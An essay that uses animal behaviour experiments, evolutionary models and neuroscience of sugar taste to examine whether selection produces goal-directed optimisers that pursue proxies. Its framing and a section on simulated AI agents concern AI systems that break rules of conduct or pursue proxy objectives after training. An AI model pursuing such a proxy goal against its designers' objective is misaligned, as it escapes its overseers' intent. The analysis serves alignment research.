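In the 1930s, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of the modern study of animal behaviour, investigated how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of her nest. She stretches her neck over the egg and rolls it back with the underside of her bill. If an experimenter removes the egg after she has started, she often keeps drawing her bill back to the nest, but the sideways movements that keep the egg from slipping away stop because they depend on contact with it. The act therefore combines a fixed movement that can continue without the egg with movements that adjust to the egg as it rolls.

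Tinbergen also worked with exaggerated artificial stimuli. An oystercatcher, a shore bird, will try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of her own. Herring gull chicks, which peck at a red spot on a parent's bill to get food, peck more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of the parent's head. Large eggs and red contrasts are proxies in the same sense as in the maze with red doors. Following them worked in the ancestral environment, which had no giant eggs or banded rods, so nothing selected for an upper limit on the response.

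A goose that keeps making the egg-rolling movement after the egg is gone is following a fixed routine, at least in that part of the movement. An oystercatcher that prefers a giant egg is responding to size, a cue that differs from fitness, but so would an animal that planned how to get the largest egg available. A preference for exaggerated stimuli therefore shows which proxy an animal responds to, but not whether it searches for ways to get it.

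Adjusting to new conditions is not enough to show that an organism has a goal, since a rule can take the conditions as its input. Even a plant adjusts in this way. A shoot bends towards a window because a hormone collects on its shaded side and makes the cells there grow longer. If someone moves the pot, the shoot changes direction as though it were seeking light, but it will also bend towards a blue lamp too dim to feed it, and nothing in the plant compares one direction of growth with another.

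### Taking away the value of food

Psychologists have a test that separates the two explanations better. They change how much an animal wants an outcome, without letting it practise the action that used to produce the outcome. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this with rats that pressed a lever for food. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe the steps:

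1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for one kind of food, such as sugar pellets. It also receives grain pellets, which arrive whatever it does.
2. The experimenters remove the lever. They let the rat eat sugar pellets and then make it ill, until it refuses to eat them.
3. They put the lever back and count the presses. Pressing no longer produces any food.

After the first step, an observer cannot tell why the rat presses the lever. It may press out of habit, a link between seeing the lever and pressing it that earlier rewards strengthened. Or it may press because it knows that pressing produces sugar pellets and it wants them. The second step cannot weaken the habit, because there is no lever to press, so a purely habitual rat should press as much as before, while a rat that presses to get sugar pellets should press less. The third step must take place without food, because a single pellet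 could immediately teach the rat that pressing now has an unpleasant result.

Illness might also make a rat press less in general. Adams and Dickinson therefore gave a control group an aversion to the free food instead of the food they had worked for. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group. Further tests, in which pressing the lever produced food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. In the second experiment, the two foods had alternated within each session, so the rats had received both in the same surroundings. The difference in pressing must therefore have come from what the rats had learned about the lever and its food.

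Perez and Dickinson define an action as goal-directed if it results from both a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action causes it. Devaluation tests the desire. To test the belief, experimenters can break the connection between action and outcome, for example by delivering the food just as often when the animal does nothing. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that rodents, primates and some birds respond to both kinds of change. By this standard, nobody has shown that *Sphex* has a goal. Moving the cricket doesn't test for one, because it changes neither the cricket's value to the wasp nor the effect of dragging it in.

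### What the rat wants

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, looked more closely at the desire. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse. The reward was water until the last training session, when it was a sugar solution for thirty minutes. Eight rats then got an injection that made them ill. The other eight got the same injection six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sugar.

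The two groups behaved alike in the sugar session. The rats that were about to get the immediate injection performed the first action 5.8 times a minute and the second 6.9 times, and the other rats performed them 5.5 and 6.5 times. The next day, with no sugar available, the immediate-injection rats performed the second action clearly less often than the other group (F = 11.9) but the first about as often (F < 1). For a rat that had to pull and then press, the illness had reduced pressing but not pulling.

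In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill straight after the sugar, and half of them then tasted it again before the test. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues infer that the first action depends on a value the rat has stored for sugar, which it revises only by direct experience. They attribute the immediate fall in the second action to a Pavlovian process, in which events close to the reward affect behaviour through their association with it rather than through the rat's knowledge of what the action achieves.

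This makes devaluation harder to interpret than the three steps suggest. Performance can fall without goal-directed control, as the second action shows, and an animal may keep performing a goal-directed action because it has not yet learned that it dislikes the outcome. Similarly, *The positive valence system* reports that rats trained to press for food when hungry press less when full only after they have eaten that food on a full stomach.

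The analogy would predict that an animal with goals will pursue things that correlated with fitness, and the rat does. It works for a taste whose value it has learned, and that value does not directly track even its current need for food or water. But almost any animal would fit this prediction, because only an animal that pursued fitness itself would contradict it. The rat also shows that selection need not specify a goal in detail. Its ancestors never encountered a lever or a sugar pellet, but they passed on a way of acquiring values, and illness or hunger can later change the values the rat acquires.

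### When rats form habits

Adams and Dickinson's result was not the first attempt. Perez and Dickinson report that three earlier studies, from 1974 to 1980, found no effect of devaluation on lever-pressing, and they trace the difference to how the rats earned their food. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of producing a pellet. The unsuccessful studies used interval schedules, on which a new pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, as nectar takes time to refill in a flower. If a rat presses at a rate B, it gets pellets at a rate Y:

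$$Y_{\text{ratio}} = nB, \qquad Y_{\text{interval}} = \frac{B}{tB + a}$$

Here n is the chance that a press produces a pellet, t is the average wait before a new pellet becomes available, and a is a constant that depends on the experiment. Suppose n is 0.1, t is one minute and a is 1. If a rat goes from 10 to 20 presses a minute, it gets 2 pellets a minute instead of 1 on the ratio schedule, but only 0.95 instead of 0.91 on the interval schedule. Perez and Dickinson argue that the rat learns what pressing does by noticing that more presses bring more pellets, which is harder to notice on an interval schedule because extra presses bring so few extra pellets.

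In a 1983 experiment, Dickinson and his colleagues paired rats on ratio and interval schedules so that a press had the same chance of a reward on both. Devaluing the food reduced pressing only in the rats trained on ratio schedules. The same held when the experimenters matched the rate of rewards instead. In a later experiment, however, rats that could choose between two levers with different foods did become sensitive to devaluation, even though both levers ran on interval schedules.

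In the standard account, practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* summarises the classic finding: after moderate training, rats press less for food that has been devalued, but after extensive training they keep pressing for food they would refuse. Dickinson argued that this happens because a highly practised rat no longer experiences any correlation between changes in how it performs and changes in what it gets, not because of the amount of practice itself. He concluded that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the training.

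Later results show that long practice does not always produce habits, so the claim that practice makes behaviour automatic, like the story of *Sphex*, oversimplifies the evidence. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that goal-directed control seemed to grow with further training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol on a ratio schedule were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, although individual rats changed in different directions. The evidence that practice produces habits is weaker still in people. *A Sequential Sampling Approach* lists humans among the species in which researchers have replicated the classic effect, but de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*,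 tried and failed to induce habits in people in all five of their experiments.

Goals and habits can also control the same action at the same time. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) describes two separable influences on a rat's performance, and Perez and Dickinson's model adds their contributions. Suppose a rat presses a lever ten times a minute, six because it wants the food and four out of habit. If devaluation removes all the goal-directed presses, the rat will still press four times a minute. A second rat that starts with four goal-directed presses and six habitual ones will still press six times. The two rats behave identically before devaluation and differ only in degree afterwards, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether such a rat is goal-directed.

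### Learning a maze without a reward

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists thought that animals learn only links between stimuli and responses, and that rewards strengthen these links. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze have different sensitivities to devaluation of expected outcome* lists work by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik among the findings that challenged this view. In their best-known experiment, published in 1930, hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with many dead ends. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer wrong turns. Another group never found food and improved much less. A third group first found food on the eleventh day, and the next day made about as few errors as the rats that had found food from the start.

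The rats had learned the layout of the maze during the ten unrewarded days, but their behaviour showed little sign of it until food gave them a reason to use it. Tolman called this latent learning. One rewarded run seems too little to strengthen a separate habit at each junction, so the rats probably combined their knowledge of the maze with the discovery that it contained food.

In devaluation, a rat abandons a practised action because its outcome has lost value. Latent learning shows that a rat can also take a route that no reward has trained it to take, once the place it leads to gains value. This second result is more relevant to the fear about AI, which concerns systems that use general knowledge to pursue a goal. It also means that someone who had watched the unrewarded rats for ten days would have underestimated what they could do.

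### Whether a goal-directed rat is an optimiser

By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the rat would need both an explicit internal objective and a search process to count as an optimiser. Devaluation provides some evidence of the objective, because the rat's behaviour depends on a stored value for the pellets and changes when that value changes. The experiment does not show in what form the brain stores the value.

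Search is harder to establish. Perez and Dickinson describe a reinforcement-learning account in which the animal does search. It learns a model of which actions lead to which situations, then searches the model, estimates the value of each available action and takes the best. An animal that works like this is an optimiser by the strict definition. But they also describe an associative account, in which experience strengthens a link between the action and its outcome. The thought of pressing might bring to mind the pellet, and the pellet might bring up disgust, which holds the rat back. That is enough to explain why it presses less without any comparison of options, so a test with a single lever cannot distinguish the two accounts.

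The rats in Tolman and Honzik's maze had to find a route through many junctions, which makes search more plausible. But flexible behaviour does not guarantee that an animal is searching. *What can associative learning do for planning?* simulated two studies in which orangutans, bonobos and ravens appeared to plan ahead. A model that learned the values of stimuli and behaviours by association reproduced the main patterns in the results. The animals may still have planned, but their success in those studies does not prove it.

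A goal-directed rat may therefore be a mesa-optimiser, but this has not been established. How much this matters depends on the reason for asking. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that pursue a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives. They admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. If it is not necessary, an animal or a model could pass the devaluation test, carry its goal into new conditions and pursue it competently there without the kind of search included in their definition.

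## Models and simulations of why selection produces learners with goals

Experiments on rats have not settled whether a goal-directed animal searches among its options. Theorists instead ask when a process that selects only on results would do better by building something that searches, and what that thing should search for. Some answers come from a few lines of algebra, and others from simulated populations whose members breed, learn and die.

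### When search pays

Noughts and crosses has so few positions that simple rules give perfect play, so a base optimiser would gain nothing by producing a player that searches. Chess has far too many positions for simple rules to give perfect play. In 2019, the best chess programs combined learned heuristics with a hand-written search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues, writing that year, suggest that search does well in such games because heuristics have to work in every situation the system might meet, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the current one.

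Their toy model turns this into a budget. It measures optimisation power in bits, and each bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking the best of 32 options takes five bits. The base optimiser has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. If it spends everything on heuristics, each kind of situation gets P/N bits. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits in whatever situation comes up. The remaining bits go to heuristics and have to stretch over all N kinds. The total for any one situation is

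$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and the base optimiser chooses the x that makes this largest, as long as f(x) is no more than P.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. If, for illustration, P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², setting the derivative to zero gives x = N/2.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best strength of search (x) | Total with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
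| 40 | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |

With 100 kinds of situation, the formula gives a search strength of 50, which would require 2,500 bits. The budget allows a strength of only 31.6, and that leaves nothing for heuristics. On these assumptions, the whole budget goes to search when there are 64 or more kinds of situation. As the environment becomes more varied, the total falls, but search accounts for a growing share of it.

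Hubinger and colleagues apply this to plants and animals. Selection has to spread its effect on a plant over a wide range of conditions, so the plant's rules stay simple. By contrast, an animal with a nervous system can work out what to do from what it perceives at the time.

The assumption that f(x) = x² favours search because the first bits of search then take up almost no space, so some search raises the total even in an environment with one kind of situation. In practice, half a search procedure may be useless. Suppose that any search requires another 100 bits. With 10 kinds of situation, the best search then gives a total of 92.5, which is worse than the 100 from heuristics alone. The two are equal at 20 kinds, and at 40 search gives 32.5, compared with 25 from heuristics alone. A process that improves its product in small steps may also never reach a search procedure that would raise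 the total, if the half-built versions all do worse. Hubinger and colleagues raise this problem separately, but the formula does not include it.

They also admit that N is vague, since it depends on how finely one divides up the environment. The model treats every kind of situation as needing a completely different policy, though a rule such as "stay away from cliffs" helps in many of them. It also assumes that a search is equally hard to build however varied the environment is, and it ignores the time and energy needed to run one, which a brain uses when it deliberates. The model therefore gives a reason to expect more search in more varied environments, but no way to predict how much variety is enough.

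Hubinger and colleagues' second argument is based on description length. Listing every turn in a long maze takes more space than describing a general method for finding a path. A base optimiser biased towards short descriptions might therefore produce a search algorithm that can solve any maze, even if training contained only one. Evolution has a strong bias of this kind because it can shape a brain only through DNA. Gradient descent sets the weights directly, so it lacks that bias, although it may favour simple solutions for other reasons.

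### Why the search should have a proxy as its goal

The formula counts every bit of search as a bit of success, which assumes that the search serves the base objective. If the product instead pursues a proxy, each bit of search might add only half a bit of success. With 40 kinds of situation and the original cost function of x², the best strength of search would then fall from 20 to 10 and total success from 35 to 27.5, which is still more than the 25 from heuristics alone. Selection can therefore favour a search with the wrong goal if the alternative is no search.

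Hubinger and colleagues argue that selection can supply a proxy instead of the right goal because a proxy saves computation. They imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation because selection has in effect already done it.

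Pursuing a proxy saves computation only where the proxy has a fairly stable causal connection with the base objective. Complex environments offer larger savings and more proxies, so Hubinger and colleagues expect more pressure towards proxies there. They also point out that penalising a model for slow computation should make it less likely to search at all, but more likely to pursue a proxy if it does search.

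The order in which abilities develop may matter too. An agent that pursues a proxy needs to know how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective, it must also know how the proxy affects the base objective, which is of little use until it knows how to affect the proxy. A process that works by small improvements might therefore produce agents that are good at pursuing proxies first, and agents that pursue the base objective only later, if at all. Hubinger and colleagues call this an informal argument.

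### Why offspring make a poor guide

Economists had reached similar conclusions in a different way. They usually take people's preferences as given, but some asked why natural selection would produce creatures with preferences instead of fixed responses.

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studied a bandit problem, in which an individual repeatedly chooses among options with unknown odds, such as a row of slot machines. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the individual values it. Robson showed that individuals whose utility function reflects their expected rate of producing offspring can adapt rapidly to any odds, including ones their ancestors never faced, using a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that does best whatever the odds must implicitly contain that same utility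 function.

Robson uses "implicit" to mean that an observer could infer the utility function from the individual's choices. An animal could meet that condition without representing an objective or comparing options, much as one can describe a bottle cap as maximising something. The result explains why a flexible rule beats a fixed response in a changeable world, but the rule may still be a heuristic rather than an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

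Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare the same division of labour to running a firm. The owner cannot watch everything, so she leaves daily decisions to a manager and designs a contract that gives him suitable incentives. Suppose an animal can look for berries or fish, each in several places. If the best places had stayed the same for thousands of generations, selection could have fixed the animal's behaviour directly. If they change too fast for that, the animal does better to find them itself, guided by an inherited liking for a mixed diet whose benefits it could not discover in one lifetime.

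Robson and Robalino then ask why the animal should care about food at all, and not just about offspring. Their answer is that offspring are too few to learn from. In their example, option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has the probabilities the other way round. An individual without inherited preferences tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. It commits to A with probability

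$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot 2\cdot\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

and so makes the wrong choice a third of the time. Three trials of each option would raise its chance of choosing correctly only to 79% and would take about nine offspring, whereas couples in a population of steady size average only two that survive to breed.

An individual born with a preference for A always chooses correctly. Leaving aside the offspring from the trials, it averages 5/3 offspring, while the experimenter averages 14/9. With this advantage of about 7% a generation, individuals born with the preference would have about twice as many descendants after ten generations from the same starting numbers. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) explain the general point in terms of where the information comes from. A long evolutionary history has established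 that food is good for an animal, and the animal itself can find out where the food is.

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) argues that Robson's account of humans overlooks relevant ideas from elsewhere in evolutionary theory, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Even without this objection, the models show only that a utility function would have been useful, not that selection produced one.

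### Built-in values as corrections for bad judgement

One reason selection makes individuals value things other than offspring is that offspring are scarce. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, derive another reason from the mistakes individuals make in judging their situation.

In their model, an individual has one chance to accept or refuse something, such as food that a rival is guarding. If it accepts, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it refuses, with probability q. It gets an imperfect clue about each probability and has to convert both clues into estimates by the same rule, however reliable each clue is. Let δ be its estimate of p − q. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to the individual, and eating is worth y for its own sake. It therefore eats if

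$$y + \delta > 0$$

Selection adjusts y. If y is zero, the individual eats only when it believes that eating will help it reproduce. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta \mid \delta = -y) = 0$$

where Δ is the true difference between p and q. The individual should be undecided in exactly those cases where the two choices are equally good on average. If it interprets its clues correctly, the best y is zero, and caring only about descendants works better than any taste for food. If it misinterprets them, the best y is almost always something else.

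In one example, the chance of success after eating, p, varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the individual can see it exactly. The chance of success after refusing, q, is always 1/3, but the individual's clue about it is random noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. An individual that cares only about success often refuses food because the noise makes refusing look safe, and it succeeds 50% of the time. The best value to place on eating is 1/3, which raises the success rate to about 52.5%. An individual that knew q would reach about 55.6%. The taste for food therefore makes up for part of the success the individual loses by not knowing q.

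Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust tastes much more easily than it can improve an individual's beliefs. If some individuals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the ones who eat the right amount, however complicated the effects of carrots are. For individuals to know why that amount is right, selection would have to produce a brain with innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body. Samuelson and Swinkels note that a summary of what people now know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages and would probably still be less useful than people's tastes.

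The strength of a taste need not match the importance of its object. If an animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it, it needs no separate liking for courtship. Tastes also have to be stronger where judgement is worse. If the true advantage of eating averages 0.1 + 0.5δ when an individual estimates it at δ, the best strength for the taste for eating, y, is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the estimates are less informative and the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best y is 1, which is as much as success is worth, and the individual eats almost regardless of its estimate. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an example. People have some control over it, but the urge becomes irresistible within seconds, and they would rarely have good reason to resist.

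The best tastes for selection to give an individual can depend on options the individual does not take. Ancestral hunters could learn a lot about the dangers of a particular hunt, but much less about whether a famine was coming. So it would have helped them to follow their own judgement about whether to hunt, but to find it hard to leave meat already in front of them. Selection could have produced this behaviour by making uneaten meat unpleasant to look at. Someone with this taste might order a steak and wish they had never entered the restaurant. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that this inner conflict need not be a mistake or a result of modern conditions.

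In this model, the gap between human motives and fitness is the best design available to selection, and it exists in the ancestral environment before anything changes. People who use the analogy tend to present the gap as a failure by selection. A base optimiser should produce the same kind of gap whenever the systems it produces have an imperfect understanding of how their actions affect the base objective. As their understanding improves, further selection should push y back towards zero. But if an AI learns something new about the world after training, selection has already stopped, and nothing would push y back.

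Samuelson and Swinkels assume that individuals maximise their utility, so their model explains what an optimiser should value but not why selection would build one. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues does roughly the reverse.

### Learning that makes a target easier to find

Simulations can test whether selection produces the learners that such models favour. The best known is from Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each simulated organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of them was useful. Each connection had its own gene with three possible forms. One form made the connection, one left it out, and one, written "?", installed a switch that the organism could set during its lifetime. The organism tried random switch settings and kept them if they produced the useful network.

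There are 2²⁰ possible arrangements, or about a million. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections is no fitter than one with none, so selection can't favor any organism until one happens to have all 20 right. Learning lets selection favor organisms with some correct genes and no wrong ones, because they have a chance of finding the rest. The following figures assume that each organism gets 1,000 tries.

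| Genes fixed correctly | Switches to set | Possible settings | Chance of finding the good network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 15 | 5 | 32 | Almost 100% |

Each correct gene now improves an organism's chances, so correct genes spread. Organisms pass on only the genes they were born with, not what they learn. In the simulation, populations of learners found the good network after producing far fewer than a million organisms, while populations that could not learn never found it. Even if a non-learner had been born with the good network, mating would probably have broken up its combination of genes in the next generation.

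Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Through it, selection can favour learning even in an environment with only one kind of situation, which the toy model does not capture. The effect also reduces learning later on. Because the good network stayed the same, correct genes gradually replaced switches, and the organisms had less to learn. The replacement slowed near the end, because an organism with only a few switches sets them correctly almost at once and gains little from having the answer at birth.

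Hinton and Nowlan built the goal into their simulation, so it does not show that selection produces organisms with goals. Every organism could already try out settings and stop when it reached the good network. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge in a footnote that an organism must somehow be able to recognise success before the Baldwin effect can begin. They add that some traits now fixed in the genes may once have been goals that an organism's ancestors had to learn to achieve.

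They also chose a problem that is extremely hard for selection alone, and they accept that the effect is of little interest when partial solutions already bring some benefit. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, used a similar simulation to argue that cooperation can help in a comparable way, so learning may not be the only way to overcome the difficulty. Pagliuca (2023), in *Learning and evolution*, reports that after more than three decades researchers still disagree about whether adding learning to evolution finds better solutions. In his own experiments, whether it did depended on conditions such as noise during learning and selection.

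### Populations that inherit their own rewards

In a realistic environment, an animal's senses supply a huge amount of information, but very little of it directly indicates how well the animal is doing or how it should change its behaviour. A review also called *Learning and evolution* suggests that selection can solve this problem by producing animals that turn what they sense into their own reward signal.

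Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated a world in which selection could produce learners with goals. Each organism inherited the starting weights of two neural networks: an action network, which determined its behavior, and an evaluation network, which rated its circumstances as better or worse. During its life, the organism adjusted its action network according to those ratings. Ackley and Littman did not specify what counted as good, so natural selection was the only feedback on the evaluations. Organisms with misleading evaluations learned harmful habits and tended to die.

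Populations that combined learning with evolution were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one of them. This simulation is closer to the analogy than Hinton and Nowlan's, because selection shaped the criterion by which each organism learned. That criterion relied on proxies for fitness, since an organism can evaluate only what it senses. Survival shows that the evaluations were good enough for that world, but not how closely they tracked fitness or what they would have favoured in another world. The organisms were also not necessarily optimisers, because the evaluation network trained the action network, which could then respond to what it sensed without comparing possible actions.

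*Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) shows what happens when the built-in reward leaves out something that fitness requires. The simulation placed 500 agents on a 200 by 200 grid with 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. An agent lost twice as much energy from eating a poisonous plant as it gained from eating an edible one. Agents died when they ran out of energy or reached 7,300 days old. They could mate after 1,000 days, but each parent gave a third of its energy to the child.

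In simulations by Griffioen and colleagues, agents inherited tendencies to choose certain actions, and in some runs they could also adjust these tendencies by reinforcement learning. Without learning, the population died out after about 1,000 days. When agents could learn with energy as the reward, the population lasted much longer but had nearly died out after 15,000 days. Mating used energy and provided none, so the agents learned to avoid it. When the experimenters added a separate reward for mating that was always positive, learning could sustain a viable population.

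Energy is a sensible proxy, because no agent can survive without it. Agents that learned to pursue it became better at staying alive but stopped producing enough offspring to replace themselves. The analogy would have predicted this behaviour, but the result does not show what selection would do, because the experimenters chose both rewards by hand. Over enough generations, selection might have produced a reward for mating itself, if the population had survived that long. Less obviously, learning also kept poorly adapted agents alive, which prevented selection from acting against their inherited faults.

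A built-in reward can also work better than fitness itself. Suppose an agent's fitness is the amount it eats over its lifetime, and all its food comes in boxes that stay empty until halfway through its life. If eating is its only source of reward, it has nothing to learn from until the food arrives. If it also gets a reward for opening boxes, it can learn to open them before the food arrives, and it should then eat more once it does.

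The reasoning is close to that of Samuelson and Swinkels. The better reward differs from fitness because the agent has limited time and experience, and the reward makes up for some of what the agent cannot work out. But this imagined case only identifies a reward that selection ought to favour. A real population would have to reach that reward in small steps, and might die out first.

### Selection among learners and fixed rules in 2026

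Brennan and colleagues also compare fixed rules with learning in their work on AI agents that people copy or discard. The two actions in their 80/20 example stand for completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The simplest agents always complete the task, so they do well only where nothing else brings a reward. A second kind gives fixed weights to the task and the rule. If the weight on the task is positive, such an agent will break the rule when the task is valuable enough, even in situations where people never reward breaking it.

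The third kind learns by counting how often each choice was rewarded in each type of situation. With enough experience, it arrives at the split that makes its lineage grow fastest. This supports the economists' view that selection favours learners where nobody can specify the right behaviour in advance. But the learner continues to learn whichever behaviour its environment rewards. Suppose it has counted 90 rewards for following the rule and 10 for completing the task. If people then put it in an environment that rewards only the task, 81 more rewards would make it choose the task more often than the rule. An agent with twice as much experience in the same proportions would need 161, and one that forgets old rewards would need fewer.

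Brennan and colleagues found that memory and the choice of training target also mattered in small neural networks, though they do not claim that the same mechanisms operate in deployed language models. Their idealised learner only keeps a tally and acts in proportion to it, so it is flexible but not an optimiser. Selection for flexibility can therefore produce a learner much simpler than one that searches. Determining whether selection produced search in humans requires evidence about the brain.

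## The human brain and the taste for sugar

Most people who use the evolution analogy have humans in mind, and Hubinger and colleagues treat the human brain as a mesa-optimiser that selection produced. The usual example is the taste for sweet food, which was hard to find for most of human history and gave more energy to the people who liked it. Their descendants still like it, but shops now sell it cheaply and many people eat more than is good for them. Biologists have studied most of the steps between the genes and the craving for sugar.

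### From a gene to a craving

Selection can affect the taste for sugar only by changing which genes are common. Some of the genes involved code for receptor proteins, which *Scientific American* describes as coiled molecules that respond to specific chemical signatures. Two of these proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, pair up in the taste cells of the tongue and respond to sugars. The cells send a signal to the brainstem, which relays it to the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and guide learning. The response is stronger when a person is hungry than when they are full.

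Learning depends partly on dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use as a signal. In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded these cells in monkeys. The cells fired when a monkey unexpectedly got fruit juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, they fired at the cue instead, and if no juice followed, they went quiet at about the time it was due. Many researchers conclude that the cells signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In the simplest model, this difference corrects the expectation V:

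$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Here r is the reward and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a child with a learning rate of 0.3 initially expects no reward from ice cream, but each taste gives a reward of 10. The expectation rises to 3 after the first taste, 5.1 after the second and 6.6 after the third.

The genome builds the circuits that produce the reward r when sugar touches the tongue, and those that update the learned value V. The value of V for ice cream depends on what a child happens to eat, so the genome does not contain it. Adults have also learned where the shops are and how long ice cream lasts outside a freezer. People therefore inherit the response to sweetness, but learn to want particular foods and to plan how to get them.

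Newborns provide evidence that the taste for sugar is partly inherited. In the 1970s, the physiologist Jacob Steiner put sweet, sour and bitter liquids on the tongues of babies who had not yet been fed. Sweet liquids relaxed their faces and made them suck, while bitter ones made them gape and turn away. Babies born without most of the forebrain reacted in much the same way, so the reaction does not need the parts of the brain that do most of the learning. Nobody had taught the babies that sugar is food, though they did have some experience of taste, since a fetus swallows amniotic fluid.

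Comparisons between species show that the response to sugar varies with diet. Xia Li and colleagues reported in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (2005) that domestic cats lack 247 letters of DNA from the gene for T1R2. The gene no longer works, and cats show no interest in sugar. Tigers and cheetahs have the same deletion. In 2012, Peihua Jiang and colleagues examined twelve other species from the same order of mammals and found broken versions of the gene in seven, all strict meat-eaters. The mutations differed, so the loss had happened several times. Meat contains almost no sugar, so an animal that lives on it loses little when the receptor fails.

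Birds lost T1R2, part of the usual sweet receptor, long ago, but selection gave hummingbirds, which live largely on nectar, another way to taste sugar. Maude Baldwin and colleagues found in 2014 that hummingbirds detect it with a modified version of the receptor that other animals use for savoury tastes. In hummingbirds, as in cats, where selection stopped maintaining the sweet receptor, a change in the receptor was enough to change what the animal seeks out.

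### Habits, plans and a game in two steps

The best-known test of whether people plan is from *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011), by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues. Seventeen participants each played about 200 rounds of a game:

1. The participant chose symbol A or symbol B. Symbol A led to a blue pair of symbols 70% of the time and to a green pair 30% of the time. Symbol B had the opposite odds.
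2. The participant chose one symbol from the pair that appeared, and it either paid money or did not. The chances of a payment drifted slowly, so there was always something to learn.

Rounds in which something unlikely happens help show how a participant makes choices. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands on the green pair against the odds, and wins. Someone who repeats whatever was last rewarded will choose A again, while someone who plans will lean toward B, because green now looks better and B is more likely to lead to it. If the best green symbol seems to win 60% of the time and the best blue one 40%, the estimated chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 for B and 0.46 for A.

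The participants used both habit and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but the effect was weaker when that choice had been unlikely to lead to the winning pair, as planning predicts.

Later studies questioned whether people mix habit and planning in this game. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that some elaborate habits can look like planning. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people given clearer instructions planned almost all the time, and that some of the apparent habit may have come from participants misunderstanding the rules.

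The game has only two opening moves, so it involves very little search. Everyday life provides better evidence. Chess players consider and reject lines of play, and people choosing a flat write down and compare rents and travel times. At least some of what the human brain does therefore fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, which no one has shown for the rat.

The definition also requires an explicit objective, and people meet this requirement less neatly. Someone who wants ice cream may also want to lose weight, and which desire wins depends on hunger, company and the time of day. The term "mesa-objective" suggests a single scoring rule, but people seem to have something more like a set of drives and learned values that sometimes compete.

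### Why people want sugar and not descendants

Part of the explanation is that inborn wants save computation. Without them, a child who stubbed a toe would have to work out how the injury affected its chances of reproducing. Hubinger and colleagues add that such reasoning would often go wrong, so inborn wants also prevent errors. A forager who likes ripe fruit can use the time saved to work out which trees have it.

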